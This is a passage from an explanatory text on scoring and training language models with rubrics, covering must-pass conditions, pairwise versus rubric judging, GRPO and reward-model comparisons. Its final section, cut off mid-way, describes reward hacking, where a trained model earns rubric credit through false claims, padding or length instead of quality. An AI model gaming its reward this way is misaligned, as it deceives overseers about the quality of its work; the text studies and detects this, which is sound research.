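One fix is to raise the weight on real places. To guarantee that no tour with an invented place beats a tour without one, that weight has to exceed the other three combined (2.0). At 2.1, C drops to 0.49 and D rises to 0.76. But the gap between Answers A and B, which both name only real places, shrinks from 0.14 to 0.10, and adding another criterion could break the guarantee.

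A must-pass condition is simpler. The score is zero if the answer fails the condition and the usual weighted sum if it passes. C then gets 0 and D keeps its 0.66.

The drawback is that a wrong verdict changes the score much more. If a judge wrongly marks a good tour as naming an invented place, the tour loses 0.31 under the weighted sum and its entire score under the must-pass rule. With three such conditions and a 5% chance of a wrong failure on each, about 14% of good tours would score zero. It makes sense to use few must-pass conditions and have a person check the failures.

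In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models write the judgment required in the Polish exam for members of the public-procurement appeals board. GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the judgments out of 100 on eight criteria taken from the examining committee's documents. According to Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade legal answers, GPT-4o gave the three judgments 85 to 90 points. The committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

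The rubric gives only 40 points for structure, style and language, so a judgment that scores 85 must have received at least 45 of the 60 points for legal provisions and factual analysis. The judge must therefore have overlooked or excused the errors there too, so adding up the points doesn't by itself explain the high score. A must-pass condition would have helped only if the judge had noticed that the answers failed it. Nagl points out that nobody tested such a rule on these answers, and that examiners disagree about which errors should fail a candidate.

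### Criteria that depend on one another

Answer C also gets 0.3 for the opening hours of a museum that doesn't exist. The verdict is correct, since the answer gives hours, but the hours are useless. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this false credit propagation and argues that criteria in real rubrics often depend on one another like this.

Their method, GEAR, has a model link the criteria of each rubric before any scoring. A prerequisite link means that one criterion is worth less if another fails. An activation link means that a criterion applies only in certain cases, such as a penalty for leaving out a warning, which should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. GEAR then adjusts the judge's probability that each criterion is met:

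adjusted probability = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here p is the judge's probability for the criterion, q is the adjusted probability that its prerequisite is met, and λ is the share of credit that is kept if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for activation links. A criterion with several links has one bracket for each link, and the brackets are multiplied together.

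Suppose "Gives opening hours" is strongly linked to "Names no place that does not exist". If the judge is certain that the museum is invented, the opening hours get only 20% of their credit, and C's score falls from 0.69 to 0.61, below D's 0.66. If the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the museum exists, the hours get 60% of their credit, so the penalty grows with the judge's confidence that the museum is invented.

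Lv and colleagues trained two small models with different ways of combining the same kind of verdicts. These are the average scores on three benchmarks, covering health, writing and law:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if a linked criterion fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, with the links written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
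| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Rewording the criteria produced more than half of GEAR's gain. A rubric writer can do this without new software, for example by changing the criterion to "Gives correct opening hours for real places".

The poor result for all-or-nothing links is weak evidence against using a single must-pass condition. The average HealthBench rubric had about 11 links between 11 criteria, so one wrong verdict could remove credit for several others. On cases labelled by people, all-or-nothing links kept only 23% of the credit that answers deserved on linked criteria, while GEAR kept 65%.

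The links have to be correct. With random links, Qwen's HealthBench score was 55.8, slightly below the 56.7 for the plain sum. Two annotators checked 180 of the links the model had drawn and found 91.7% of them valid, but nobody counted the links it had missed. GEAR also handles only cases where one failure makes another criterion less relevant. It couldn't express the earlier rule that the parents should have exactly one lunch, because each criterion in that rule counts against the other.

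Criteria that don't apply to an answer cause another problem. Suppose the Lisbon rubric awards 0.3 for the opening hours of any museum on the route. GEAR still divides by the full 2.9, so a perfect tour with no museums scores only 0.90. Dividing by 2.6 instead would give it full marks, even though it requires less work than a tour with museums and correct hours. Nagl describes the same dilemma in law exams, where a defensible answer to one question can mean that the next question never arises, and leaves it to the examiner to set a rule.

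### Fitting the weights to people's choices

The Lisbon weights came from the rubric's writer, but preference pairs can supply them too. The method is to put the weighted verdicts into the Bradley-Terry model in place of a reward model's number. Answers A and B get the same verdicts on steep climbs and real places, so those weights cancel out:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(0.7 − 0.3) = 0.60

This is higher than the 53% from the finished scores because those had been divided by 2.9.

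Suppose 100 people choose between the two tours and 80 pick A. The weights predicted 60, so fitting raises the weight for rest stops, which only A has, and lowers the weight for opening hours, which only B has. Each weight changes by the error, 0.20, times a step size. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 0.80 and 0.20, and the prediction rises to 65%. The steps continue until the weights differ by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, where the prediction is 80%.

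Since both weights move by the same amount, they end at 1.19 and −0.19. The choices determine only the difference between the two weights, so the negative weight doesn't show that people dislike being told opening hours. To determine each weight, we also need people to compare tours that differ only in whether they give opening hours. If 60 of 100 prefer the tour that gives them, the weight for opening hours is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and the weight for rest stops is 0.41 + 1.39 = 1.79.

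The choices between A and B can't change the weight on whether places are real. If invented places are rare in the data, fitting will provide little information about how much they matter, however angry a user would be to find one. This is a good reason to set must-pass conditions by hand.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a small real example. Its researchers wanted to predict when people prefer a chatbot answer that draws on stored information about them. They had a model derive criteria from people's choices, 12 in one run, and fitted a weight for each to 291 strong preferences. The quantity to minimise was

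average of −log(probability given to the person's choice) + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

where λ now sets how strongly the second term pulls the weights towards zero, so that a few odd choices can't produce a huge weight. On people left out of the fitting, the weighted criteria predicted 72.8% of choices, compared with 59.6% for a model judge asked directly. With so few pairs, the first figure could be off by about five points, but the gap is much larger than that.

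Fitted weights still go into a sum, so a tour can still make up for an invented museum with enough benches.

### Lawyers who scored and lawyers who compared

If people can say which answer is better, asking them that may be simpler than asking for verdicts. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks from commercial legal work, such as drafting a checklist for a share purchase. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three quality levels, following instructions to make each answer's depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance all "excellent", all "good" or all "intermediate".

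For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task and never used both on the same one. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements:

| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
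| Single judgements that favour the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For the rubric, the second row counts how often the higher-level answer got the higher score, with ties as half.

The methods look much further apart in the first row than in the second because the first row pools many lawyers' judgements before ranking the levels. If each judgement is independently right 67% of the time, the majority of 17 judgements is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. The first row is more relevant to someone who can collect many judgements per task, and the second to someone who will ask one lawyer once.

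The rubric's criteria rarely separated the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. When they compared excellent answers with intermediate ones, the excellent answer got more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. This could be a weakness of these rubrics. Criteria based on whether a memo covers a certain clause won't distinguish a shallow discussion of the clause from a deep one.

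Deductions caused another problem when a model did the scoring. GPT-5.4 gave intermediate, good and excellent answers an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, in the intended order. But it took off 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults, leaving 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent answers came last. Without the deductions, it ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing them made little difference when the lawyers did the scoring.

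### How much of the advantage is length

The intended order isn't an independent measure of quality. An experienced lawyer found the differences realistic, but in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons the higher-level answer was also the longer one. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers' choices did.

Yang and colleagues therefore brought 12 of the lawyers back to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the other one to be longer than it. The share of choices for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the longer answer gets the same advantage L in both rounds, and the excellent answer's other qualities add Q, then

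before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the original advantage over chance is associated with length. With length balanced, lawyers would pick the excellent answer 57% of the time, not much more than the rubric's 54.2%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different sets of pairs and length may have helped the rubric scores too. The lawyers weren't necessarily biased, since longer memos, including the rewritten ones, may contain more useful analysis. But the experiment is much weaker evidence for comparing answers than the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 suggests.

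Nagl also objects that the three levels changed every quality together, while real answers are better in some ways and worse in others. Yang and colleagues tested such mixed answers with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and comparing answers helped it about as much as before. They didn't repeat this test with lawyers.

In another legal study, *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026), a model graded exams in four subjects from leading US law schools. With a detailed rubric, its grades correlated with the professor's at up to 0.93. Nagl reports that the model did no better when it used the rubric to compare scripts in pairs than when it scored them against the rubric.

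The two studies measured success differently. Cope and colleagues used agreement with the professor whose rubric the model was using, which probably helped rubric scoring. Yang and colleagues used levels that tracked length, which probably helped comparison. Neither study settles which method is better at finding the answer that would best serve a client or student.

### What comparison costs, and when to use it

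The lawyers took less than half as long to compare two answers as to score one, but the number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers. Three answers make three pairs, while n answers make n(n − 1)/2. At the lawyers' median speeds, scoring ten answers would take 47 minutes and comparing all 45 pairs would take 86. Comparing nine of the answers with the tenth would take 17 minutes, but the ranking would then depend heavily on that one answer.

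Model judges can also favour whichever answer comes first. The usual remedy is to ask again with the order reversed and accept only a choice that stays the same, which doubles the number of calls to the judge. Reversing the order does not correct a preference for longer answers.

The most basic limitation is that a comparison has no absolute standard. If every tour sends the parents to an invented museum, one of them still wins. A comparison also comes without reasons unless someone asks for them, and a tour's rank can change when other tours are added. Nagl thinks this makes comparison alone unsuitable for grading exams, where German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade.

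So comparison suits choices among the answers at hand, such as choosing between Answers C and D, picking the best of several drafts, or ranking chatbots on a leaderboard, particularly when quality is hard to spell out. A rubric is better for deciding whether an answer is good enough to send, finding out what to fix, or checking whether a chatbot has got worse since last month. For example, a travel company that wants to stop its chatbot from inventing museums needs a separate verdict on each answer.

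### Comparing with a rubric

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. A judge model reads two answers, lists how they differ, and writes weighted criteria about those differences. It follows a "meta-rubric", a general guide to which kinds of criteria matter and which failures are unacceptable. The judge then compares the first answer with the second on each criterion, scoring it from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and the system takes the weighted average of the scores.

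For the Lisbon tours, the criteria would concern only rest stops and opening hours. If Answer A is much better on rest stops and slightly worse on opening hours, the result is

(0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1)) / (0.7 + 0.3) = 1.1

in A's favour. Unlike a bare preference, this records why A won, and unlike a yes-or-no verdict, it can give partial credit to a tour with a rest stop every seventy minutes.

The average still lets strengths on some criteria offset failures on others, and it still only compares answers with each other. Jia and colleagues therefore check each answer individually for requirements that a program can verify, such as a word limit. A failed check can rule the answer out or lower its score. An invented museum would be harder to catch this way, because the program would need a reliable list of real museums.

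The same judge model was right on 90.7% of RewardBench2 when it compared answers and 86.1% when it scored them separately. Accuracy was 86.2% with criteria written from the request alone, and 88.9% when the judge saw both answers but didn't list their differences first. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from building the criteria around the answers, although this risks bias.

Jia and colleagues also used the comparisons as a training reward. To avoid comparing every pair, they picked one of the model's answers to each request at random and compared the rest with it, so 16 answers needed 15 comparisons instead of 120. The trained model averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, versus 69.4 when the reward came from scoring answers separately. Just over half of that difference came from JudgeMark-v2, and the model trained on comparisons did slightly worse on EQ-Bench.

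## Training a model on rubric scores

A rubric score can also serve as a reward for training the policy, the model that writes the answers.

### One training step

Most developers who train on rubrics use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics. The policy writes several answers to the same request, a judge gives verdicts on each, and the weighted sum of the verdicts is the reward. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

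advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four Lisbon tours. Two get the same verdicts as Answers A and B, and two are new:

| Tour | Criteria missed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opening hours | 26/29 = 0.90 | 1.28 |
| B | Rest stops | 22/29 = 0.76 | 0.52 |
| E | Opening hours, real places | 17/29 = 0.59 | −0.43 |
| F | Steep climbs, rest stops | 12/29 = 0.41 | −1.38 |

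The mean is 0.66 and the standard deviation is 0.18. The update makes the text of tours A and B more likely and the text of E and F less likely. For each token (a word or part of a word), let ρ be its new probability divided by its old one. The update maximises the average of

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage) − β × KL

where "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, KL measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, and β sets the penalty for moving. With ε at 0.2, making a token in tour A 20% more likely contributes 1.2 × 1.28 = 1.54. Making it 50% more likely contributes the same 1.54, so there is nothing to gain from a bigger change in one step. The policy then writes new answers and the process repeats.

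Every token in a tour gets the same advantage, so the update discourages the correct opening hours in tour F along with the staircases. Over many groups this mostly evens out, because correct opening hours also appear in good tours.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a judge's mistake on a minor criterion matter as much as one on a major criterion. Suppose all four tours meet every criterion, but the judge wrongly fails one of them on opening hours. That tour gets an advantage of −1.73, a heavier penalty than tour F got for sending elderly parents up the stairways of the Alfama. A wrong verdict on steep climbs would have led to the same penalty, because a criterion's weight cancels out when the verdicts differ on that criterion alone.

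Tour E sends the parents to an invented museum, but its advantage is only −0.43. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes each essential criterion a must-pass condition. If real places were the only essential criterion for Lisbon, this rule would lower tour E's advantage to −1.49, the lowest of the four. The paper's system also uses a program to check any criterion that comes down to a number, a time or a fixed phrase. On 15 tests that combine images and text, training with this system scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training that rewarded only correct final answers, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the must-pass rule.

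### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, sampling 16 answers per request. They had about 20,000 medical requests and a similar number of scientific ones. That was far too many for experts to write rubrics by hand, so language models wrote them, using a reference answer to each request. The researchers planned for 7 to 20 criteria per request, and the average was 7.5.

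One request is for the dose of sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the whole deficit quickly is dangerous. The rubric has separate criteria for the formula, the lower dose and the reason for it.

The researchers tried two ways of turning such a rubric into a reward. Explicit aggregation is the weighted sum used for the Lisbon rubric. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation produced better models overall. Gunjal and colleagues think fixed weights are brittle, but acknowledge that explicit sums are easier to interpret.

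Their most informative experiment used HealthBench, because it comes with physicians' criteria. They trained on 3,500 of its conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
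| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with a bare mark, a rubric alone added 8.1 points and a reference answer alone added 7.8. The two together added 12.0, so they seem to supply some of the same information. The last two rows suggest that a model given a good answer can write a rubric that works about as well for training as a physician's, though the results are too close to show that models write better ones. The large rubric gap on RubricBench conflicts with this less than it seems to, because the models there had no reference answer and the pairs were deliberately deceptive.

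Weighting the criteria by importance seems to have mattered little. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise" and "response contains correct information", did worse than rubrics written for each request. The bicarbonate question helps explain why. An answer that recommends all 780 milliequivalents with neat, correct arithmetic could pass every item on such a list unless the judge knew the dose was wrong. If the judge can't tell a right dose from a wrong one, differences in conciseness determine the advantages, so the policy learns style rather than correct dosing.

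Shared criteria can work if the relevant ones are chosen for each conversation. *Health-SCORE* (2026) does this by selecting from a common set. On HealthBench, training on the selected criteria beat training on either fixed criteria or newly generated rubrics, and came close to training on the physicians' own criteria. Sun and colleagues' results with a shared bank of criteria also support this approach.

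The scores from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. In its own comparison, *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports HealthBench scores of 31.2 for the Rubrics as Rewards method and 36.0 for a system that revises rubrics during training. A version with one shared rubric for all requests scored 35.6, further evidence that a shared rubric isn't necessarily poor. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports 67.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model that first learned from a teacher's corrections to its own outputs, and 58.3% without that stage. Its judge graded differently, so those figures can't be compared with the 35.9%.

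Higher rubric scores don't always mean more medical knowledge. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), rubric training raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3's score from 9.5 to 33.2 on the hard part of HealthBench. Of five other medical tests, the model's score rose on two and fell on three, with the largest drop from 22.4 to 17.6. These results come from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

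### When every answer passes

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. Once all four tours avoid steep climbs, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the mean removes it, whatever its weight. A criterion that no tour meets is equally useless for training, however important it is to the user. *RuACT* (2026) found that 60.9% of the criteria it checked against groups of answers were met by every answer in the group or by none.

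The reward can level off quickly when the rubrics are fixed. In *DRACO* (2026), which trains models to carry out long tasks, the reward under fixed rubrics reached the mid-90s (out of 100) within about 25 steps. With new criteria written for each group of answers, it averaged between 67 and 74. The reward was lower because the new criteria were harder, not because the answers were worse. The model writing the criteria had instructions to look for things that at least one answer would probably fail. When the researchers applied the fixed rubrics to answers from one of the models trained on new criteria, it scored 91.3.

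Updating the rubric on a schedule may not be enough. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that alternates between training the policy and training a rubric writer. In 27% to 32% of groups, every answer got an identical reward, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. By step 1,000, the share was 44%.

Equal scores can also mean that the answers are alike, in which case a better rubric won't help. The proposed method, RACE, therefore measures how varied the answers are. It skips groups of near-identical answers and retrains the rubric writer on groups where the answers differ but the scores don't. RACE beat the fixed timetable on all eight test tasks.

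RACE retrains the writer by rewarding a new rubric for widening the gap between two answers in the direction the old rubric favoured. This is a weakness because the old rubric barely separated the answers in these cases, so its ranking may be little better than chance.

For criteria that no answer meets, *RuACT* gives the criteria to a frozen copy of the model and trains the policy to match the copy's word-by-word predictions. After training, the policy met 42.9% of these criteria without being given them. Ordinary GRPO reached 35.0%, so many of the criteria would have been met anyway as the policy improved.

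Changing the criteria makes progress harder to measure. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that a higher score may reflect new criteria rather than a better model. The obvious precaution is to keep a separate, fixed rubric for testing.

### Adding criteria during training

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) started with human-written rubrics for about 3,400 requests and added criteria during training. The initial rubrics had roughly 10 criteria each for everyday requests and 18 for scientific ones.

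Their example is a request for a way to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives credit for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this, but one adds that the test is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant fact about acidic conditions. Both get full marks, and the rubric's writer could hardly have foreseen either addition.

At each training step, the system pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a "control" model, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. A language model reads each pair and turns any differences that the rubric misses into new weighted criteria. The system removes duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria, and adds these to the human-written rubric before computing the rewards.

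These are the results for everyday requests, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first column uses human-written criteria only. AlpacaEval has a judge compare the model's answers with those of a reference model:

| Training reward | Rubric score | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 58.8 | 42.2% | 26.9% |
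| Model-written rubrics | 58.8 | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Human-written, plus comparisons with the original model | 62.7 | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Human-written, plus comparisons with the previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The 25-point rise in AlpacaEval wins, from 30.0% to 55.0%, shrinks to about two points after the adjustment for length. Whichever reward the models were trained on, much of what they learned was evidently to write more. The benefit of the added criteria depended less on length. They gained 2.4 to 3.5 points over the human-written rubrics alone after the adjustment. On the fixed rubrics, comparing pairs was no better than reading single answers, but it did better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 38.1% against 33.6%.

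Rezaei and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to add criteria. They assume that what the user wants is a weighted sum of criteria, some in the rubric and some missing from it. The error in each training update is then at most

(typical size of an update's gradient) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

If the Lisbon rubric lacks "fits into one day" at a weight of 1.0, adding it lowers this limit. But the proof covers only criteria that the user cares about, at the correct weights. An unnecessary criterion adds its own error, and the proof gives no way to tell whether the language model has found one of these or a criterion the user cares about.

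### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Online Rubrics Elicitation compares answers at about the policy's current level. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues for comparing much better answers, because training depends mostly on how the reward ranks the best ones.

They start from a known result about the ideal outcome of training with a penalty for drifting from the original model:

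new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

The exponential makes high-reward answers dominate. Suppose the correct reward is an answer's rank among everything the original model might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and β is 0.1. Using their formula, we can calculate how often the trained model's answer would beat one from the original model:

| How the reward ranks answers | Wins against the original model |
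|---|---|
| Correctly | 90.0% |
| Worst half in reverse order | 89.8% |
| Best half in reverse order | 59.5% |

Ranking the worst half of answers in reverse order does almost no harm, because the trained model rarely writes those answers. The calculation assumes that the reward never gives two answers the same score. Real rubrics often do, and Zhang and colleagues set out to fix ties among good answers. So the formula supports their focus on the best answers but doesn't quite cover their case.

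The method starts with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the request alone. It uses this rubric to score a pool of answers from strong models, then has GPT-4.1 refine the rubric to distinguish between the top two. It repeats these steps with the new rubric. In one medical example, both answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric also included a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

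They used each version of the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base on medical questions, and compared the results with Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size:

| Training reward | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric from the request alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of very good answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
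| Refined with four such pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four pairs from 16 different models | 34.4% | 0.351 |
| Reward model trained on preference pairs | 26.8% | 0.304 |

Refinement also raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6% in finance and from 31.3% to 39.7% on general requests. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so some of these gains may reflect biases particular to that model. The HealthBench scores are more reliable evidence because they use physicians' criteria.

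Even the refined rubrics often failed to separate strong answers. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, refinement raised the rubrics' rate of agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences from 40.3% to 47.9%. In about half the pairs, the refined rubrics still gave both answers the same score or scored the wrong one higher. Ties counted as disagreement, so the 47.9% rate isn't worse than guessing.

### Rubrics or a reward model

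Rubrics don't always beat a reward model, as the last row of that table shows. The reward model, trained on GPT-4.1's preferences between the policy's own answers, beat both the unrefined rubric and the one refined with a pair of good answers. It did about as well as the rubric refined with one very good pair, and only the rubrics refined with four pairs clearly beat it. The refined rubrics also used answers from stronger models, but adding such answers to the reward model's training data raised its wins only to 30.7% and left its HealthBench score unchanged.

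*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 real requests, after reading answers of varying quality so it could list how they failed. The same model then scored two answers to each request on every item. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on any single item, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the better answer in each pair. They used direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of pairs, rather than GRPO.

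| Source of the preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

Only checklists improved every score. The third row is the clearest evidence for them, because it uses the same judge and omits only the checklist. But the paper's title overstates the result. FollowBench and InFoBench count how many of a request's stated requirements an answer satisfies, which is close to what the checklists reward. Skywork did better on the two tests of general conversation, and it still led on AlpacaEval after scores were adjusted for length (41.5 against 37.1).

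Later work is also inconclusive. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested Rubicon-Preview, a public model trained on rubrics, and found the opposite pattern. The model's scores rose on Arena-Hard but fell on two instruction-following tests.

A reward's accuracy at picking the preferred answer is a poor guide to how well it trains a model. Skywork scored well above the checklists on RewardBench (93.0% to 71.4% on safety, for example), but training with it made the policy worse on FollowBench. Rubrics can also be more accurate than reward models. The system of Jia and colleagues averaged 89.4% on four preference tests, 5.1 points above the best open reward model.

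Reward models and rubrics need different data. A reward model needs preference pairs, from about 5,000 in *Chasing the Tail* to 26 million for the reward model that Auto-Rubric beat. A rubric can be made without pairs, but it needs a capable model to write and apply it, and it works much better with reference answers or strong examples. This makes rubrics attractive in specialised fields such as medicine, where good answers exist but large collections of comparisons don't.

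Scoring an answer with a rubric takes more compute than scoring it with a reward model, which reads each answer once. With 16 answers per request and an average of 7.5 criteria, judging each criterion separately takes 120 calls to a judge, while judging the whole rubric at once takes 16. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 scores for each checklist item, which took 92 hours on eight high-end processors, while training the policy took about three hours. Using five scores instead of 25 cut grading to 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from exam design to judge only selected criteria and give more weight to verdicts that are more informative about an answer's quality.

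A rubric is much easier to correct than a reward model, which needs new comparisons and retraining. In early trials, the checklist-trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so Viswanathan and colleagues added one item to every checklist to check whether the response addresses the request directly and in a suitable style. Corrections can have side effects, though. When Rezaei and colleagues added the same item to their human-written rubrics, the score on everyday requests fell from 61.0 to 59.4.

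### Scripts, stories and research plans

Creative writing has no reference answer, and a story can be good in ways that no one foresaw when writing the rubric. Wu and colleagues' AMARIS keeps a record of how the model being trained has behaved and which rubric changes worked. A language model uses this record to close a loophole, raise the standard or leave the rubric alone. On WritingBench, a test of varied writing tasks, the original model scored 45.2. A model trained on a large existing collection of rubrics scored 56.9, and AMARIS with a shared rubric scored 60.4.

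*RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of one such revision in training for script writing. The researchers copied a partly trained model, then continued training one copy with the old rubric and the other with a revised one. The second copy's lead grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20. The gain is small, but the copies had identical histories until then, so only the revision or chance could explain it.

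Language models did the scoring in AMARIS, so its gains may partly reflect preferences that such judges share. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the model's output. The researchers wanted a model that could draft a research plan for a given goal, such as keeping software documentation up to date automatically. Running the experiments in every plan would have been far too slow, so they looked for criteria in research that others had already finished.

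A language model extracted a goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers. Some criteria came from the goal's stated constraints and others from what the researchers had found necessary. The policy, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, wrote plans from the goals alone, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them using the rubrics. A plan earned credit for a criterion only if the relevant part also satisfied seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.

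In tests on a smaller policy, general guidelines and specific criteria each helped, but using both worked better. The policy initially satisfied 12.0% of criteria. Training raised this to 20.9% with the general guidelines alone, 19.8% with the specific criteria alone, and 23.3% with both. Using both without the penalty for drifting from the original model raised it to 29.7%.

Twenty-five experts then compared plans from the 30-billion-parameter model before and after training, covering 100 goals with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and rated its plans 7.9 out of 10 for usefulness on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. These expert judgments are better evidence than another model's scores, particularly because a panel of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts (a kappa of about 0.30).

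Training also carried over between fields. A policy trained only on medical goals improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, as graded by the model panel. Training on thousands of different rubrics seems to have taught the model something general about planning. Popham thought that criteria written for a single task teach a student little that transfers, which may still be true of one rubric.

The experts' consistent complaint was that the trained model's plans were less feasible. They preferred its plans on feasibility only 36% of the time, and found them slightly less clear to carry out. Goel and colleagues had capped plans at 750 words because answers that mention more things score higher on rubrics. The cap limited a plan's length but not the amount of work it proposed, and the grading model was poor at detecting unnecessary work. A one-page Lisbon itinerary could have the same problem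 if it listed eight worthwhile stops that would exhaust two parents by lunchtime.

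## Detecting when training exploits the rubric

The experts who found the trained model's research plans less feasible had noticed a mild case of reward hacking, where training raises the measured reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. With a rubric, this can happen in two ways.

A Lisbon tour plan might say "gentle walking throughout" and then send the parents up the stairways of the Alfama. A judge that accepts the claim gives credit by mistake, and a better judge would catch it. Another plan might avoid every hill, stop hourly, give correct opening hours and name only real places, but cram in 14 stops and finish at ten at night. It scores 1.00 and every verdict is right, yet the parents are exhausted. A better judge wouldn't help here, because the rubric doesn't limit the number of stops or the length of the day.

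In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for false credit by using a different judge with the same rubric, and for omissions by judging outputs without it.

### Credit that better judges refuse

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical requests and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 scientific ones. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not affect training.

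Every 25 steps, they calculated the exploitation rate on 300 test requests:

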